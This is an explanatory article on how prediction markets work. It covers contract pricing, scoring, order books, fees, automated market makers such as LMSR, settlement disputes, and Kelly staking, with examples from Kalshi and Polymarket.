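# How prediction markets work, and why they accept any forecasting method

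## What a prediction market is

A prediction market is an exchange where people and programs trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event may be an election result, a football game, next month's inflation figure or a minister's resignation. Traders buy these contracts from one another at prices they agree on. A contract is worth more when its event is more likely, so its price serves as a forecast. American regulators call the contracts "event contracts"; economists have also called the exchanges information markets and event futures.

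### The $1 contract

If Yes contracts on a candidate winning a Senate seat trade at 40 cents, a trader can buy 100 of them for $40. If the candidate wins, the contracts pay $100, a profit of $60. If the candidate loses, they pay nothing and the trader loses the $40. The trader can also sell the contracts at the current price at any time before election night.

The opposite bet is a No contract, which pays $1 if the candidate does not win. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so when Yes costs 40 cents, No costs about 60. Selling a Yes contract at 40 cents is equivalent to buying a No contract at 60 cents. Either way, the trader loses 60 cents if the candidate wins and gains 40 cents otherwise.

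A trader chooses a side by comparing the price with their own probability. If that probability is *q* and a Yes contract costs *p* dollars, the trader expects the contract to return *q* dollars on average, for a profit of *q* − *p*. At a price of $0.40, 100 Yes contracts cost $40. Someone who believes the candidate has a 50% chance expects $50 back, a gain of $10, and buys Yes. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects only $30 back from Yes and buys No instead, because 100 No contracts cost $60 and return $70 on average, also a gain of $10. Only a trader who believes the chance is exactly 40% has no reason to trade, since neither contract offers an expected profit.

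If most of the money belongs to people who think the chance is 50%, they buy up the offers at 40 cents and the price rises, whereas it falls if most of the money belongs to people who think the chance is 30%. The price settles where the money bet on Yes balances the money bet on No, which is why people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance, called the contract's implied probability.

In *Prediction Markets* (2004), an early survey, the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that reading holds exactly only if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average gain and not about how widely the result can swing. They thought this assumption reasonable for the small sums people then staked. (Fees, the cost of tying up money and a taste for long shots can also pull a price away from the probability.) They require sensible traders only for the marginal trade, the one that sets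 the price. They also warn against taking phrases like "the market's expectation" literally, because a market's median expectation can differ from the median expectation of the people trading in it.

Their opening example is a contract that the offshore exchange Tradesports listed in the summer of 2003. It paid $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, a senior official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was out of his post by the end of August. The contract first traded near $40, which implied a probability of about 40%. On 31 July news reports cited Pentagon insiders who knew of a coming resignation, and within minutes the price jumped to about $80, hours before the story was widely known. The reports gave no date, however, and the price fell back toward $50 as August went on. It closed at $96 on 12 August, the day Poindexter wrote that he would resign on the 29th.

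### Contracts that pay on a number

The Poindexter contract was all-or-nothing, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz call "winner-take-all", and nearly everything below concerns contracts of that kind. Two other designs are common for predicting an amount rather than whether an event will happen.

An index contract pays in proportion to a number. In the first Iowa market, in 1988, contracts on Bush, Dukakis and the other candidates paid 2½ cents for each percentage point of the presidential vote the candidate won, so a contract on a candidate with 53% of the vote paid $1.325. The price of an index contract gives the mean of what traders expect. A price of $1.30 would have implied an expected vote share of 52%.

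In a spread contract, the price stays fixed and the cutoff moves. Traders pay $1 to receive $2 if a candidate's share of the vote exceeds the cutoff, and they bid on what the cutoff should be. Point spreads in football betting work the same way. An even-money bet is fair only when both results are equally likely, so the cutoff settles at the median, which can be far from the mean. If a film has a 90% chance of earning $20 million and a 10% chance of earning $200 million, the median is $20 million but the mean is $38 million.

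Several all-or-nothing contracts on the same number provide more information than a single contract. If "more than 50% of the vote" trades at 70 cents and "more than 52%" trades at 45 cents, the prices imply a 25% chance of a result between the two. With enough cutoffs, the prices give the whole distribution. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a way to measure how unsure traders are with two index contracts, one paying on the number *y* and the other on its square. The standard deviation is the square root of E[*y*²] − E[*y*]². If the contracts trade at 52 and 2,713, that is the square root of 2,713 − 2,704, or 3 percentage points.

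### Bookmakers, polls, tournaments and play money

A bookmaker also sells bets that pay if an event happens, but the bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet. Bookmakers lose money when customers win, so many limit customers who win too often. An exchange matches traders with one another, through a list of standing offers or sometimes a pricing formula, and earns its fee whoever is right. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, relies on this difference in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule it proposed in June. The agency wrote that participants set the price of an event contract by buying and selling, whereas in legal sports gambling the gaming company typically controls the odds. In practice the difference is less clear, because Kalshi, the largest US exchange, sometimes takes part in the transactions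 it arranges, as the law professor Steve Vladeck points out in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026).

Prediction markets also have no clear border with ordinary finance. People trade event contracts to forecast an outcome, to insure themselves against it, or for fun. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found some mix of these motives in most markets of this type, from company shares to bets on the Super Bowl.

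Pollsters ask a sample of people about themselves, usually how they plan to vote, and weight the answers so that the sample resembles the electorate. Traders in a prediction market bet on the outcome, however they plan to vote themselves, and move the price more by staking more. They read polls, among other things, before they bet.

Forecasting tournaments resemble prediction markets more closely. Participants state probabilities, and the organiser scores them once the outcomes are known. Participants don't need a counterparty, and the organiser averages their forecasts by some rule, perhaps giving more weight to people with good records. On an exchange, trading averages the forecasts, weighted by the money behind them.

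Some exchanges use a virtual currency. Players on the Hollywood Stock Exchange use one to speculate on box-office takings and Oscar winners, and NewsFutures let traders exchange theirs for monthly prizes such as a television. The contracts work as they do on other exchanges. A trader who forecasts badly mostly loses standing among the other players and the ability to make large bets next time.

### Scoring a forecast

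To compare a market price with a poll, a statistical model or an AI system, researchers need a number for how good a forecast was. The commonest is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap between that and the stated probability, and average over all the forecasts. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for Yes and No separately, which doubles every figure.)

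Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A 70% forecast costs −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. Here too lower is better. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
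| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A Brier score can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Suppose 100 contracts traded at 70 cents. If about 70 of the events happened, the prices were well calibrated. If only 55 did, the contracts were overpriced. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 70% for 20 of the events, of which 14 happen, and 20% for the other 80, of which 16 happen. The second is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.17 by distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones.

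### From Wall Street bets to Kalshi

People have bet on public events for centuries. Betting on the next pope was already considered an old practice in 1503, and New Yorkers openly traded bets on presidential elections from the 1880s to the 1940s. Modern academic prediction markets began with a 1988 market at the University of Iowa, which grew into the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders can risk up to $500 of real money. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a plan for a market in geopolitical events after critics attacked it as "terrorism futures". A year later the CFTC approved HedgeStreet, the first commercial prediction market to operate as a regulated exchange. Two companies now dominate: Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange. In October 2024 Kalshi won a lawsuit against the CFTC that let it offer election contracts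 again, and the range of contracts has widened greatly since.

Trading has also grown. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, a Pew Research Center analysis, put the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at $0.8 billion in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. Sport accounted for most of the increase from May to July. Elections made these markets famous but are now a small part of the business. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on all of the year's US elections, about a twentieth of the two exchanges' volume in July alone.

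Figures for the autumn are higher still. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports that total for a single week in late September, with 80.5% of it on Kalshi. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) attributes the October figure to an estimate by the venture-capital investor a16z crypto. The October figure is notional volume, which usually counts each contract at its full $1 payout. Counted this way, a buyer who pays $40 for 100 contracts at 40 cents each adds $100 to the total, so notional volume can overstate the money people have at stake.

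The legal position in the United States is unsettled. The CFTC claims exclusive authority over event contracts on the exchanges it registers, while many states want to apply their own gambling laws to the sports contracts. According to Vladeck, three federal appeals courts had split two to one on the question by 9 November 2026, and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that on 4 December the agency approved its final rule on public-interest reviews of event contracts involving gaming, war, terrorism, assassination and crime.

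### An order and a stake

The design of a prediction market has little to do with how traders arrive at their forecasts. To place an order, a trader names a contract, a side, a price and a quantity, and puts up the money to cover it, without giving reasons. A political scientist with a polling model, a fan with a hunch and a program that reads the newswires all enter the same information, and the exchange pays them by the same rule at settlement. This makes the market strategy-agnostic. Its defenders claim that it can therefore combine forecasts from methods its operators do not understand and may never have heard of.

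## How trades are matched, priced and settled

A contract begins with a question and a written rule for answering it. On the regulated American exchanges, the operator writes both, files them with the CFTC and certifies that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act. It can then list the contract without waiting for the agency's permission. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Terry Duffy, chairman of the derivatives exchange CME Group, complained that exchanges had filed 2,500 of these self-certifications since January 2025 without opposition to any of them. Traders may soon be able to start the process themselves. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi recently posted documentation for markets on request. A user would ask for a contract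 on the weather at a certain place and time, or on the postponement of a concert, and professional traders would reply with prices.

When an event contract is first listed, nobody owns any of it. Unlike company stock, it has no issuer and no fixed supply. Two traders create a pair of contracts whenever they take opposite sides.

### Two buyers for every dollar

Suppose Ann will pay 60 cents for a Yes contract and Bill will pay 40 cents for a No. The exchange takes both payments, gives each of them their contract, and holds the combined dollar until the outcome is known. Then it pays the dollar to whoever was right. The exchange never owes more than it already holds, so the outcome doesn't affect its finances.

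On Polymarket, a program on the blockchain holds the dollar. Users can put up $1 of collateral to "mint" a Yes and a No together, and later "merge" the two to release the $1. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes this process and archives 1.2 billion trade records from the exchange's first-generation trading system. On ForecastEx, an exchange run by the broker Interactive Brokers, the two buyers pay $1.01 between them, and the exchange keeps the extra cent as its fee.

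Ann does not have to wait for the outcome. If the price of Yes rises to 75 cents, she can sell her contract to a newcomer, Carol, for a gain of 15 cents. Carol takes Ann's place, and the exchange still holds the same dollar backing the same pair of contracts. If Bill wants to sell his No at the same time, no newcomer is needed. The exchange cancels the pair and pays 75 cents of the dollar to Ann and 25 to Bill. Ann has then made 15 cents and Bill has lost 15.

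Traders can therefore buy and sell the same pair many times, while only one dollar backs it. This is another reason trading volume is a poor measure of the money at stake.

### The order book

Ann and Bill need some way to find each other. On most large exchanges they do so through an order book, a list of everyone's standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Kalshi gives an example in its help pages. The highest bid for Yes is 71 cents, for 75,000 contracts, and the lowest offer to sell Yes is 74 cents, for 5,010 contracts. The same orders look like this from the two sides:

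| Contract | Highest bid | Lowest asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 71 cents (75,000 contracts) | 74 cents (5,010 contracts) |
| No | 26 cents (5,010 contracts) | 29 cents (75,000 contracts) |

The second row contains no new orders, since a bid of 26 cents for No is the same as an offer of Yes at 74 cents. Kalshi's page for programmers, *Get Multiple Market Orderbooks*, explains that the exchange publishes only the bids for Yes and No, because anyone can work out the asking prices by subtracting the opposite bids from $1. Bill's bid of 40 cents for No is likewise an offer of Yes at 60 cents, so it matches Ann's bid of 60 cents for Yes even though neither of them owns anything to sell.

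The gap between the highest bid and the lowest asking price is the bid-ask spread, here 3 cents. A trader who buys Yes at 74 cents and immediately sells gets back only 71. The spread also makes the implied probability less clear, since the latest trade may have been at either the bid or the asking price. Many people use the midpoint, here 72.5 cents. According to InGame (2026), a trade publication, spreads are often 1 to 2 cents in busy markets on major sports or politics, and 5 to 10 cents or more in obscure ones. The spread can't be smaller than the smallest price step the exchange allows. Polymarket's *Changelog* (2026) records that in July the exchange cut this step to a quarter of a cent for its main World Cup markets so that traders could quote more closely.

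Suppose a trader sends in an order for 6,000 Yes contracts at up to 74 cents. The exchange fills 5,010 of them at once, for $3,707.40, which uses up everything on offer at that price. The other 990 stay in the book as an unfilled bid at 74 cents, now the highest. The exchange may also match a large order with several smaller ones. In an example from Qin and Yang, two sellers fill one trader's $100 order for Yes, $60 from one and $40 from the other. Polymarket's own computers match the orders, and the blockchain records each resulting trade.

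### Makers and takers

The trader who bought 5,010 contracts immediately was a taker, meaning they accepted offers already in the order book. For the remaining 990, the trader was a maker, meaning they posted an offer and waited for someone to accept it. Makers and takers face different fees and expect to make money in different ways.

A professional maker usually posts offers on both sides. In Kalshi's example, a maker bids 71 cents for Yes and 26 cents for No. If traders accept both bids, the maker owns one Yes and one No contract, which together cost 97 cents and pay $1 whatever happens. The maker earns 3 cents without having any view on the event.

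The maker risks having only one bid filled because news has changed the contract's value. Suppose the contract is on a football match and the home side scores, so that Yes is now worth 85 cents. A fast trader can buy Yes at 74 cents before the maker withdraws the offer, and the maker loses 11 cents a contract on average. Makers protect themselves by quoting wider spreads, offering fewer contracts at a time or running faster software. To help makers, Polymarket began charging takers in January in its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets, where fast programs had profited from offers that makers had not yet had time to update (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*).

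A small share of traders does most of this work. Qin and Yang counted about 1.2 million maker addresses on Polymarket's first-generation system, and the top 1% of them accounted for 84.1% of maker volume. The top 1% of taker addresses accounted for 69.7% of taker volume. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher. Exchanges also pay firms to stay in the market. Under a programme that Kalshi filed with the CFTC, effective from March 2024, firms had to quote both sides continuously during set hours, with a maximum spread and a minimum size, to receive incentives.

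The maker's share of the dollar can be much larger than the taker's. A parlay, which pays only if several outcomes all happen, is usually cheap, and a buyer who pays 14 cents for one needs a maker to put up the other 86. Polymarket opened parlays to all users of its US exchange in August 2026, and Tupikova reports $8.7 million of parlay volume on one day, of which takers had staked $1.2 million. Tupikova takes the gap as a sign that professional makers are quoting to few public traders, but long odds would produce the same gap if the volume counts full payouts, as it usually does.

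### What Kalshi and Polymarket charge

Both exchanges charge most takers by the same formula:

fee = rate × number of contracts × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the price in dollars. Kalshi's *Fees* page describes the fee as a charge on expected earnings. A buyer at price *p* wins 1 − *p* if the bet succeeds. If the price equals the probability of success, the expected winnings are *p*(1 − *p*). The fee is highest at 50 cents and falls toward zero as the price approaches $0 or $1. It is the same for Yes at 80 cents as for No at 20 cents.

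Kalshi's standard rate is 0.07, the same as in a fee schedule it filed in 2022. The rate is half that for contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices, according to InGame. Polymarket's international exchange changed its rates on 20 November 2026 and now charges takers 0.05 on sports, finance, technology and elections, and 0.01 on economics, weather, culture, most cryptocurrency contracts and non-election politics. Trading on geopolitics is free. Polymarket's separate US exchange charged 0.05 on everything when InGame last checked, on 1 September. The broker Robinhood, which passes its customers' orders to Kalshi, charges a flat 2 cents per contract.

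| Fee on 100 contracts | At 10 or 90 cents | At 40 or 60 cents | At 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi taker, standard rate | $0.63 | $1.68 | $1.75 |
| Kalshi maker, where charged | $0.16 | $0.42 | $0.44 |
| Polymarket taker, 0.05 rate | $0.45 | $1.20 | $1.25 |
| Polymarket taker, 0.01 rate | $0.09 | $0.24 | $0.25 |
| Robinhood, flat fee | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

A flat fee per contract takes the largest share of the stake on long shots. A Robinhood customer who buys 100 contracts at 10 cents pays a $2 fee on a $10 stake. Kalshi's maker fee used to be a flat quarter of a cent per contract. When Kalshi replaced it with the present formula, InGame calculated that a maker who bought only 1-cent contracts had been paying a quarter of their stake in fees.

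Makers on Kalshi pay a quarter of the taker rate in markets that have a maker fee, and nothing in the others. Allium, which supplies blockchain and exchange data, treats no maker fee as the default in its records of Kalshi trades. Kalshi charges the fee only when an order trades, so cancelling an unfilled offer is free. On parlays, however, Kalshi has charged makers half the taker rate since August 2026, except on football parlays whose parts are unrelated to one another. Polymarket charges makers nothing and returns some of the takers' fees to the busiest makers. Makers qualify for these rebates at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days. In Polymarket's example, a maker in the fourth tier whose offers brought in $100 of taker fees receives $15.

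Neither exchange charges for settlement, but a trader who closes a position early has to make a second trade and usually pays a second fee. If Ann bought her Yes contract on Kalshi at 60 cents and sold it at 75, both times as a taker, she paid fees of 1.68 cents and 1.31 cents, which left her about 12 cents of her 15-cent gain. Money tied up in a contract for months also can't earn interest elsewhere. Kalshi partly makes up for this by paying interest on customers' funds, including money in open positions, at about 3.25% a year according to InGame. Polymarket pays no interest.

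### A formula that always trades

An order book works only if someone has posted an offer. In a market with a dozen traders, such as a company's internal market on whether a product will ship on time, a buyer might wait days for a seller. An automated market maker removes the wait by quoting a price at all times and trading with anyone who accepts it. A sponsor funds the market maker and accepts a possible loss in exchange for the forecast.

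The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised in the early 2000s. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out how it works. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders now hold. The formula turns these numbers into a single amount of money:

C(*q*) = *b* ln(∑ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

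The sponsor chooses *b* in advance. Anyone who wants to trade pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. If that difference is negative, as it is for someone selling contracts back, the sponsor pays the trader. The price of outcome *i* is the derivative of C with respect to *q*ᵢ, in other words the cost of the next tiny fraction of a contract:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / ∑ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

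The prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Chen and Vaughan prove that a formula of this general kind gives prices that add up to 1 if and only if buying one contract on every outcome always costs $1. So a Yes and a No together cost $1 here, as they did for Ann and Bill.

In a Yes/No market with *b* = 100, both quantities start at zero, so both prices start at 50% and C starts at 100 ln 2 = 69.315. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that buys Yes until its price reaches 60%. The No price is then 40%, so exp(*q*/100) must be 1.5 times as large for Yes as for No. The trader therefore needs 100 ln 1.5 = 40.547 Yes contracts. Buying them raises C to 100 ln 2.5 = 91.629, so they cost 91.629 − 69.315 = $22.31. The average is about 55 cents per contract because the price rose from 50 to 60 cents as the trader bought.

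If the event happens, the 40.55 contracts pay $40.55 and the trader gains $18.23. If it does not, the trader loses the $22.31. Both figures also follow from a formula. A trader who moves the price of an outcome from *p* to *p*′ gains *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if that outcome happens, with a negative result meaning a loss. Here *b* is 100, so the result is 100 ln(0.6/0.5) = 18.23 if the event happens and 100 ln(0.4/0.5) = −22.31 if it does not. The formula is the new price's score minus the old price's score under a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe is right.

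### What the sponsor can lose

Suppose a second trader buys another 98.08 Yes contracts for $69.31, raising the price to 80%. The sponsor has now sold 138.63 Yes contracts and collected $91.63. If the event happens, the sponsor pays out $138.63 and loses $47.00. Otherwise, the sponsor keeps the $91.63.

The sponsor's $47.00 loss is 100 ln(0.8/0.5), so it depends only on the opening and final prices. Any number of trades in between would have cost the sponsor the same, because if one trader moves the price up and another moves it back, the sponsor recovers from the second what it paid the first. Because the price of Yes can't go above 100%, the loss can't exceed 100 ln(1/0.5) = $69.31. The cap for any Yes/No market that opens at 50% is *b* ln 2. With *N* outcomes that start equally likely, it is *b* ln *N*, so a ten-candidate race with *b* = 100 could cost the sponsor up to $230.26.

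The first trader can also sell before the market settles. With the price at 80%, selling the original 40.55 contracts back to the formula brings in $31.02, a profit of $8.70, and lowers the price to about 73%. If nobody else had traded in the meantime, the sale would have returned exactly the $22.31 the contracts cost.

Choosing *b* means deciding how much to spend on a steadier price:

| *b* | Contracts needed to move the price from 50% to 60% | Their cost | Price after someone spends $10 on Yes at 50% | Sponsor's maximum loss |
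|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.05 | $2.23 | 81.6% | $6.93 |
| 100 | 40.55 | $22.31 | 54.8% | $69.31 |
| 1,000 | 405.47 | $223.14 | 50.5% | $693.15 |

With a small *b*, one careless $10 bet can swing the forecast by thirty points. With a large *b*, small trades barely move the price, so a market with few participants may never reach the probability they would agree on. But a large *b* also offers more profit to someone who knows the price is wrong, and the sponsor pays for it. Choosing *b* is difficult because the sponsor has to do it before knowing how many people will trade.

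### Constant-product pools and the return to order books

A simpler formula became popular on cryptocurrency exchanges. A constant-product market maker holds a pool of Yes and No contracts and accepts any trade that keeps the number of Yes contracts multiplied by the number of No contracts the same. The price of Yes equals the fraction of the pool made up of No contracts, so the scarcer contract costs more.

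Suppose someone funds a pool with $100, which creates 100 Yes and 100 No contracts. The product of the two counts is 10,000. A trader then spends $10 on Yes, which adds ten new pairs to the pool and brings it to 110 of each. To return the product to 10,000, the pool must hold 90.91 Yes contracts, so the trader receives the other 19.09. The price of Yes is now 110/200.91, or 54.8%, nearly the same as after a $10 purchase under LMSR with *b* = 100.

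The two formulas differ more at extreme prices. Pushing the price from 50% to 99% costs $391 under that LMSR and $895 in the pool. However, whoever funded the pool can lose the entire $100, compared with $69.31 under the LMSR. Polymarket used constant-product pools before moving to an order book in late 2022, and the play-money exchange Manifold uses a variant.

The largest exchanges use order books, mainly because a formula is expensive to sponsor in a busy market. In Kalshi's example, the order book had enough bids at 71 cents to buy 75,000 Yes contracts. An LMSR sponsor would have to set *b* to about 1.56 million to buy that many while the price fell only from 71 to 70 cents. If the market had opened at 50%, the sponsor could lose up to $1.08 million on that one question. In an order book, traders put up the money themselves and place it near the prices where they expect trading to happen.

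A formula also changes its price only when someone trades. After news arrives, it keeps selling at the old price until trades move it to the new one, and the sponsor loses money on each of those trades. A human or software market maker can cancel its orders when it sees the news, although faster traders sometimes fill them first, as happened in Polymarket's 15-minute markets. The formula is still useful where there are too few traders to fill an order book, or where the sponsor is a company that wants a forecast and has a budget for it. It suits play money particularly well because the operator can create as much of the currency as the subsidy requires.

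### Who decides what happened

The final value of a contract depends on someone declaring the outcome, however traders agreed on the price. The written rule should settle most questions in advance. A contract on whether inflation will be above 3% needs to specify the index, the agency that publishes it, the month, whether the figure is rounded, and whether a later revision counts. Kalshi publishes the settlement sources for each series of contracts, with a link to the terms.

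A contract's end date matters as much as its definition of the event. The contract on Admiral Poindexter's resignation ran to the end of August, just long enough to cover his resignation taking effect on the 29th. If the contract had ended on the 20th, his resignation letter would have made it nearly worthless, because it showed that he would leave after that date. A contract on whether he would announce his resignation by the 20th would have paid in full.

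Once the source publishes the result, the exchange pays $1 for each winning contract from the money it has held since the pair was created, and the losing contracts expire. This usually takes no judgement, because a final score or an official inflation figure is hard to dispute unless someone has tampered with it.

On a regulated exchange, the operator decides how a market resolves. Kalshi's rulebook provides for an Outcome Review Committee to handle difficult cases. Traders can complain to a regulator about the company, although the company interprets a rule it wrote itself. The regulator can intervene even before an outcome is known. On 12 July 2026 Kalshi filed an emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain contracts that traders already held. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil open trades involving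 residents of Michigan.

Polymarket's international exchange instead used a procedure run by UMA, a separate blockchain project, to settle markets. In mid-2025, anyone could propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenged the proposal within two hours, it became final. A challenger also had to post a bond. If the dispute continued, holders of UMA's digital token voted on the outcome, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they had staked. Voters in the majority earned a reward, and the other voters lost a little of their stake.

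The vote is attractive because no single company controls the answer. But voters could own the contracts they were ruling on, and they were rewarded for agreeing with the majority, which might be wrong. When the facts are clear, everyone expects the others to vote for the obvious answer, so the majority is right. If the contract's wording is unclear, however, a voter has reason to guess what others will say.

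### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

In 2025 Polymarket listed a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. He had appeared in military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The contract would pay if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Its rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for settling the question, but did not define a suit.

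On 24 June Zelensky wore a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie, to a NATO summit in The Hague. Several news organisations called it a suit. Someone proposed Yes as the outcome, and others disputed the proposal. Polymarket then posted a note that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

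In July the token holders ruled that the answer was No, after people had traded more than $200 million of the contract. Losing traders accused large token holders of voting for their own bets. Winning traders could point out that the rule required a consensus and that news outlets plainly disagreed with each other. The rule's wording gave some support to both readings. A rule that required "a jacket and trousers of the same cloth", or that relied on one named newspaper, would have prevented most of the argument.

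Every contract pays on the ruling, not the event, so a trader has to forecast both. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the chance of a Yes ruling is 90% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. A Yes contract is then worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5 cents. For a football result, the ruling almost always matches the event, so a trader can nearly ignore the difference. In the suit market after 24 June, the photographs were public and only the ruling was in doubt, so the price depended almost entirely on how traders expected the voters to rule. A trader who was certain that Zelensky had worn a suit, but gave the voters only a 20% chance of agreeing, should have paid no more than 20 cents for Yes.

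## How the payoff rewards a forecast better than the price

A trader expects to gain the difference between their own probability and the price, but what they earn on average depends on the true chance of the event. Call that chance *t*, the price *q* and the trader's forecast *p*. (Work on betting usually assigns the letters this way, although the fee formula above used *p* for the price.) Someone who buys at *q* gains 1 − *q* with probability *t* and loses *q* with probability 1 − *t*, so the average profit on one contract is

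*t*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *t*)*q* = *t* − *q*

A No contract costs 1 − *q* and earns *q* − *t* on average. The trader's forecast affects profit only through which side the trader chooses and how many contracts they buy. The trader's edge, *p* − *q*, is an estimate of the profit per contract and is only as accurate as the forecast.

### Winning often and losing money

A trader breaks even when their win rate matches the price they pay, which means winning 95% of the time with 95-cent contracts. Suppose a football team has a 90% chance of winning and a Yes contract costs 95 cents. Over ten such matches, a trader who buys one Yes contract each time would win about nine times, gaining 5 cents each, and lose 95 cents once, for a total loss of 50 cents. A trader who bought No at 5 cents on every match would lose about nine of the ten bets but come out 50 cents ahead.

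A forecast can also be poor and still make money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract priced at 50 cents whose true chance of paying out is 60%. A trader who forecasts 90% is 30 points off, while the price is only 10 points off. But the trader correctly buys Yes and makes 10 cents a contract on average, the same as a trader who forecasts 51%.

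If a forecast for a single Yes/No contract is closer than the price to the true chance, the forecast and the true chance must be on the same side of the price. The forecast therefore always indicates the profitable trade, ignoring trading costs.

A small edge is worth nothing after trading costs. In Kalshi's example order book, Yes costs 74 cents and No costs 29, so before fees a taker needs a forecast above 74% to buy Yes or below 71% to buy No. Kalshi's standard fee adds 1.35 cents to the Yes and 1.44 cents to the No, so a taker whose forecast is between about 69.6% and 75.3% has no reason to buy either.

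### How much to stake

Maximizing average profit is a bad way to decide how much to bet. If contracts priced at 50 cents are worth 60 cents on average, each one adds 10 cents of expected profit, so a trader who cared only about the average would stake everything every time and eventually lose it all. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore the long-run growth rate of money bet repeatedly.

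A trader who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth on Yes multiplies it by 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q* if the event happens and by 1 − *f* if it does not. The expected logarithm is

*p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the Kelly stake:

*f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

When the forecast *p* is below the price *q*, the trader buys No instead and stakes (*q* − *p*)/*q* of their wealth. With a forecast of 60% and a price of 50 cents, the trader buys Yes and stakes 0.10/0.50, or 20% of their wealth. A trader with $1,000 spends $200 on 400 contracts and has $1,200 if the event happens or $800 if it doesn't.

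Suppose the 60% forecast is correct and the trader makes 100 such bets in a row, starting with $1,000 and always staking the same fraction:

| Fraction staked | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average wealth over all possible runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,501 | $7,245 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $7,490 | $50,505 |
| 40% | $783 | $2.2 million |
| 60% | $0.21 | $83.5 million |

The huge averages come from a few very lucky runs. In the typical run, a trader who stakes twice the Kelly fraction slowly loses money even though every bet is in their favour, and one who stakes three times the Kelly fraction is ruined.

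Overconfidence has the same effect. If the trader believes the chance is 70% when it is really 60%, the formula tells them to stake 40%. Many bettors therefore stake half of what the formula recommends. In this example that gives up about a quarter of the growth rate and leaves room for error. (When every trader stakes the full Kelly fraction, the price becomes an average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth.)

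### Why LMSR rewards an honest forecast

The Kelly calculation treats the price as fixed. Under LMSR, Hanson's automated market maker, each purchase raises the price, so the trader also has to decide at what price to stop buying.

The formula given earlier for the trader's gain follows from the two LMSR equations. Let *x* be the number of Yes contracts that traders hold. The price of Yes is exp(*x*/*b*)/exp(C/*b*), so *x* − C equals *b* times the logarithm of the price. A buyer pays the increase in C and, if the event happens, receives the increase in *x*. Moving the price from *q* to *p* therefore earns

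- *b* ln(*p*/*q*) if the event happens
- *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not

Now suppose the trader believes *p* but considers moving the price to some other number *r*. Their expected profit is

*b* [*p* ln(*r*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*))]

The derivative of the trader's expected payoff with respect to the new price *r* is *b*[*p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)], which is zero only at *r* = *p*, so the trader does best by moving the price to exactly the probability they believe. Scoring rules with this property, including the logarithmic rule behind LMSR, are called proper.

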